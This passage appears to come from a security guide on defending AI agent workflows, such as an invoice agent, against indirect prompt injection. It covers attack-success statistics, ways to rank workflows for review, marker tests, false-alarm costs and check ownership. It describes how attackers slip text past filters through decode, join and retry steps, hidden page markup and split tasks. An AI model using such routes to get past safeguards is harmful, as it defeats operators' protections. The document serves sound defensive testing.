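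One likely reason is that some test scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt in a tenth of the scenarios and never fails in the rest. Its average failure rate on one attempt is 0.1%. After 100 attempts, attackers have succeeded in 63% of the weak scenarios and none of the others, which averages 6.3%. An operator whose workflow resembled a weak scenario would face a 63% risk, about ten times the published average. Attackers who learn from failed attempts have the opposite effect, raising the later success rate, but the totals don't show how large each effect is.

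The rows also come from different tests. According to TechFeed, Anthropic and its partners replaced Gray Swan's earlier benchmark because Claude models had nearly reached its limit. The new benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they work widely, so Opus 5's 0.2% on it doesn't mean Opus 5 is weaker than Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 scenarios of a separate test.

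On the newer benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the most resistant non-Anthropic model, and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. These comparisons come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, and are hard to check against other companies' figures. When VentureBeat compared Opus 4.8 with its rivals, only Anthropic had published success rates for repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 on known attacks, and Google gave none for Gemini 3.x.

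Repeated attempts also reduce the benefit of an imperfect check. Suppose each attempt against a workflow has a 1% chance of success, and an added filter stops half of the attempts that would have succeeded. If the attempts are independent, the attacker's chance of at least one success changes as follows.

| Attempts | Without the filter | With the filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% |
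| 500 | 99% | 92% |

Safeguards provided a similarly modest benefit in tests of Claude Opus 4.6. When the agent operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them, according to VentureBeat.

A filter can give more protection than these figures suggest if staff act on its alerts. The figures for 100 or 200 attempts apply only if nobody intervenes. In the accounts department, blocking a sender after the first flagged e-mail would prevent the next 99 attempts from that address, and the attacker would need another address to continue.

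## Which workflows should be reviewed first, and how can the review be tested?

An organisation that runs dozens of AI workflows can't review them all at once. Three questions are enough to put them in order.

1. Can outsiders write any of the text that reaches the model?
2. Does a decode, join or retry step come after the last check on that text?
3. What is the worst thing the agent could then do before a rule or a person stopped it?

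A workflow goes to the bottom of the list if outsiders can't write to it, or if its last check reads exactly what the model reads. The rest are ranked by possible damage. The workflow map shows where the unchecked steps are. If there is no map, the reviewer should assume that the workflow has an unchecked step.

The damage an injection can do depends mostly on permissions. Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, observes that it grows with the privileges of the system that reads the injection. Irreversible actions, such as payments, deletions and leaks, rank above changes to a draft. Opening a web address counts as sending data, because the address can contain a secret. If a workflow's output goes into another agent's prompt, the reviewer should also count what that agent can do.

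### Four workflows in order

| Order | Workflow | Can outsiders write to it? | Step after the last check | Worst action that nothing would stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Coding agent that reads public bug reports | Yes, anyone | Command output and errors return to the model | Running any command with a developer's credentials |
| 2 | Invoice agent with the payment rule in place | Yes, anyone who can e-mail the department | The reader decodes attachments | Paying a registered supplier for goods that never arrived, within the daily limit |
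| 3 | Research assistant with no private data, which summarises pages from approved sites | Yes, the sites' owners and commenters | A program converts pages to plain text | Giving an analyst a false summary |
| 4 | Monthly report on the company's electricity use | No, the input is numbers from its own meters | A template joins the numbers into a prompt | Misstating a figure |

The invoice agent handles money but comes second because the payment rule already limits the loss. Without that rule, it could pay any account and might need to be reviewed first. The coding agent should get narrower permissions before anybody studies its error messages, since removing the credentials takes less time than a review and protects against attacks the review would miss.

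Reviewing the electricity report would add almost nothing. The report has a join step, but no outsider can put a sentence into a meter reading. The company should ask the three questions again if somebody adds a comments column or lets a contractor upload the readings.

### What the record of real attacks supports

Prompt injection ranks first in the *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, which OWASP (2026) published in August. (OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks.) For the first time, the ranking also used incident records. ReversingLabs reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and that 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. Incidents counted for a quarter of each ranking and practitioners' votes for the rest. On incidents alone, prompt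 injection wouldn't have made the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

OWASP's explanation for the low count, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, is that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That may be right, but the count would also be low if few attackers tried, if victims didn't notice, or if a database filed an injection under the leak it caused. The list is good evidence of what practitioners worry about, but it can't be used to predict how many attacks a particular workflow will receive.

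The incident data give more support to ranking workflows by possible damage. Excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth place to third. In OWASP's September 2 announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity says that expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk. Zenity sells security for agents, so he isn't neutral.

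Criminals' prompts suggest that simple methods often work. Cisco Talos researchers studied prompt logs from the computers of people using AI for crime and for hunting software flaws (*Keep going bro, you've got this*). Users claimed to own the systems they were attacking, described the work as a security exercise, or split it across sessions and files. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding. One fraud operator had a model treat every target as approved in advance, and this carried over into each new session (Mascellino, 2026, *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*).

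These people were misusing models under their own control, so they had no need to hide text from another company's filter. An invoice department therefore can't use the logs to predict whether its attackers will use Base64. The sample also over-represents careless users, because Cisco Talos could study only the logs that people had left behind.

Surveys of the web address the question more directly, because they look for text that outsiders have planted for other people's AI systems. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses in an October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. After reviewing the matches, they confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million. Site operators had written about 81% of these injections, often to deter or confuse programs that copy their content.

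The researchers then added results from two search services for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387 injections. Of these, 8,894 were meant to disrupt AI systems, for example by making them produce nonsense, and only 13 were meant to extract data. About 70% were in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display, such as headers and comments, so a fetch tool that passes on only the visible text would remove most of them.

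In 5,200 trials, 13 models followed injected instructions in up to 8% of cases when they received a page as plain text, but in only 0.2% to 1.1% when the page's structure was intact. The workflow map should therefore include any step that converts a page to plain text, even though it seems harmless.

Google ran a similar search and also found mostly simple attempts, many of them pranks or experiments. Malicious attempts increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports findings from Forcepoint, a security company that also searched for familiar phrases. Such searches probably miss encoded text and instructions split into pieces. They also exclude private e-mail and web forms, where an attacker would be more likely to target one company.

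None of these sources gives a rate for attacks that use a decode, join or retry step. An operator has better information about its own inputs and permissions, so the ordering rule relies on those rather than on incident counts. The evidence does favour reviewing plain text that no check reads first, then unusual encodings.

### Marker tests

The accounts department has already found a gap using one harmless phrase. A full test uses a different phrase for each path, so that when a phrase appears in a prompt, testers can tell which path it took.

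1. List the paths on the workflow map and give each a random marker, such as "heron 58213". Keep a register of which marker belongs to which path. Use several digits, since a model that summarises a note may drop an odd word but is more likely to keep a number.

2. Write down the expected result before the test. For a supplier's note, the filter should receive the readable marker and the payment model should never receive it.

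3. Send each marker in every form that the path accepts. An attachment path needs plain text, Base64 and a PDF, and also a form that it should refuse, such as a ZIP file inside another. To test a join step, split the marker between two fields. To test a retry step, have a test server return an error that contains the marker. If the workflow stores text, wait for the later session that retrieves it.

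4. Record what each check received, along with every model's input and the arguments of every tool call. A log that contains only verdicts isn't enough, because "clean" could refer to the encoded version.

5. Find the first component that received the readable marker, and check whether a filter or rule had received it in that form beforehand.

Staff should run the test in a copy of the workflow, with a test supplier and a simulated bank. They should delete the markers from memory and databases afterwards, or the next test may find old ones. The results might look like this.

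| Path | Expected | Recorded | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base64 attachment | Filter receives readable text before any model | As expected | Pass |
| ZIP file inside a ZIP file | Program sets it aside | Extraction model received the text | Fail |
| Note stored for two days | Payment model never receives it | As expected | Pass |
| Error from the payment service | Agent receives only a fixed code | Agent received the full text after a time-out | Fail |

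Both failures have an obvious owner and fix. The attachment reader needs a limit on archive depth, and the time-out needs to be added to the error handler's list.

A tester can check whether a model would also obey the text by replacing the marker with a harmless request, such as a request to include a certain word in its answer. Website owners already use such requests to detect automated visitors, and Khodayari and colleagues counted 2,499 injections of this type.

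### Measuring the difference

The department should compare the workflow with and without the whole review, then switch off one new check at a time. If removing the check on joined text makes no difference to attacks, false alarms or completed work, that check may duplicate another one.

Small tests can't detect moderate improvements. If the review cuts the true attack success rate from 10% to 5%, a test needs about 430 attempts with the review and 430 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. With 20 attempts each way, the expected result is one successful attack with the review and two without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

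Protection in the live workflow should stay on while these numbers are collected. A new check can first run there in logging mode, which gives a realistic count of false alarms without delaying any invoices. This trial reveals less about attacks, since few may arrive while it runs and nobody knows how many went unnoticed.

The department also needs to replace fixed attacks with adaptive ones eventually. It should commission testers who didn't build the checks, and give them the workflow map, the responses from each attempt and enough time to revise their attacks. The contract should define success as an event a program can record, such as a payment order reaching the simulated bank or a dummy secret reaching the testers' server. It should also set the number of attempts, since success rates rise with repeated tries.

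Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, objects to the emphasis on inspection. He tells ReversingLabs that an agent generates its behaviour afresh in every run, so nobody can approve that behaviour in advance, and that operators should focus on noticing and correcting failures quickly. He is right that a successful test doesn't certify the next run. But the payment rule doesn't depend on predicting the agent's behaviour, because it checks only the payment. Operators need this rule as well as fast detection, because detection can't bring back money that has already left the account.

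### When to test again

Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection "is not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on." The tests therefore have to be easy enough to repeat. A program can send the markers every night and raise an alarm if one turns up where it shouldn't. Larger tests can follow particular changes.

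| Change | What to repeat |
| --- | --- |
| Model or model version | Attacks, ordinary tasks and responses to error codes |
| Tool or library | Markers through its inputs, results and errors |
| Prompt template | Split markers and the check on joined text |
| Gateway or filter | All markers, texts just over the length limit, and the false-alarm count |
| Agent's permissions | The three ordering questions and adaptive testing |

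Some of these changes happen without any action by the operator, such as when a vendor updates a hosted model or filter. The nightly program should therefore record version numbers where the vendor provides them. The collection should also include successful attacks from earlier tests. Rerunning them shows whether an old fault has returned, though an attacker may not repeat them.

### False alarms

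Suppose a filter scores 100,000 items, of which 1,000 are attacks. It detects 80% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate items.

```
true alarms    = 1,000 × 0.80           = 800
missed attacks = 1,000 − 800            = 200
false alarms   = (100,000 − 1,000) × 1% = 990
share correct  = 800 / (800 + 990)      = 45%
```

A filter that correctly passes 99% of legitimate items therefore produces more false alarms than true ones, because legitimate items are so much more common. An attack rate of 1% is also high for most workflows. The next table changes only the number of attacks and assumes that a clerk needs five minutes for each alarm.

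| Attacks in 100,000 items | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct | Staff time | Staff time per attack found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 800 | 990 | 45% | 149 hours | 11 minutes |
| 100 | 80 | 999 | 7% | 90 hours | 67 minutes |
| 10 | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% | 84 hours | 10.5 hours |

At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found on the web, about eight pages in a million, only one alarm in roughly 1,560 would be correct. Agents don't read random pages, so the figure for a workflow could be very different.

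These numbers are a reason not to block every flagged invoice. In the first row, the department would reject 990 legitimate invoices to stop 800 attacks, and in the last row it would reject 1,000 to stop 8. Blocking flagged pages makes more sense for a research assistant, which can usually find the same facts elsewhere.

Setting items aside avoids losing them but takes staff time. If the 100,000 items are a year's invoices, the 149 hours come to about four working weeks a year. The department has to assign that time to somebody, or the queue will grow until clerks release items without reading them. Logging alone takes the least staff time but protects nothing. It suits workflows that can do little harm, and new filters whose false-alarm rate nobody has measured.

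Clerks spend less time on review if the workflow holds only payments and outgoing messages for approval, rather than every flagged item. If only 5% of the 1,790 flagged items in the first row lead to one of these actions, clerks have about 90 decisions to make, which takes seven and a half hours. The workflow logs the other flagged items and continues processing them with restricted actions. This works only if the restrictions cover everything harmful, including storing the text for a later session.

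Operators can also check content in stages. Google used patterns to select pages, then a model to judge whether the suspicious text fitted the rest of the page, and finally people to confirm the result. Most matches from simple searches were harmless, because articles and research papers about prompt injection quote the same phrases. A security team's research assistant will encounter such harmless matches far more often than an accounts department's assistant, so the two shouldn't share a threshold for flagging text.

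Every added stage can discard true alarms as well as false ones. If a second model keeps 90% of the 800 true alarms, 80 more attacks get through, and the total detection rate drops from 80% to 72%.

The 1% false-alarm rate is an assumption until the department measures it on its own invoices. If the assumption is right, running the filter on 2,000 invoices known to be legitimate would produce about 20 false alarms, and the true rate would then probably lie between 0.6% and 1.5%. Missed attacks are harder to count. In the first row, 200 attacks are among the 98,210 accepted items, so a clerk who read 500 of them at random would expect to find about one. Planting test attacks gives a better estimate for the same effort.

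### Logs and owners

When a payment goes wrong, the log should let an investigator follow each piece of outside text from its arrival to the action. It needs the following information under one case number:

- the source label, and the text as each check received it
- each verdict, including errors and "skipped"
- the model's complete input, its reply and the proposed tool calls
- the rule that allowed or refused each call, and any human approval
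- each retry, with the original error text
- the versions of the model, filter, template and tools

Staff can then search old cases when they learn about a new attack. Anvilogic, a security vendor, describes Roccia's method of recording prompts and outputs, converting them to a standard form, and searching them for signs such as disguised text, requests for data and misuse of tools. These logs contain suppliers' private information and perhaps live attacks, so they need restricted access and a deletion date.

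Each check also needs a named owner who understands it and may change it. That person is often outside the security team.

| Check | Owner | What the owner keeps current |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment rule and supplier register | Head of accounts | Limits, approvals and active suppliers |
| Decoding and field rules | Developer of the attachment reader | Accepted formats and sizes |
| Prompt template and check on joined text | Developer of the agent | The list of text that enters each prompt |
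| Error codes and retry limits | Developer of each tool | Codes for new failures |
| Filter and gateway | Security team | Thresholds, coverage and behaviour during an outage |
| Items set aside | Accounts supervisor | Enough trained staff to clear the queue |

One more person should own the whole path, because otherwise nobody is responsible for a fault between two checks. This path owner should run the marker tests, keep the map, decide who repairs a failure and approve temporary exceptions. For example, if a supplier's invoice template triggers the filter every month, the accounts supervisor will want to exempt that supplier. The exemption should cover only that filter and template, leave the payment rule in force, and expire on a fixed date unless the path owner renews it.
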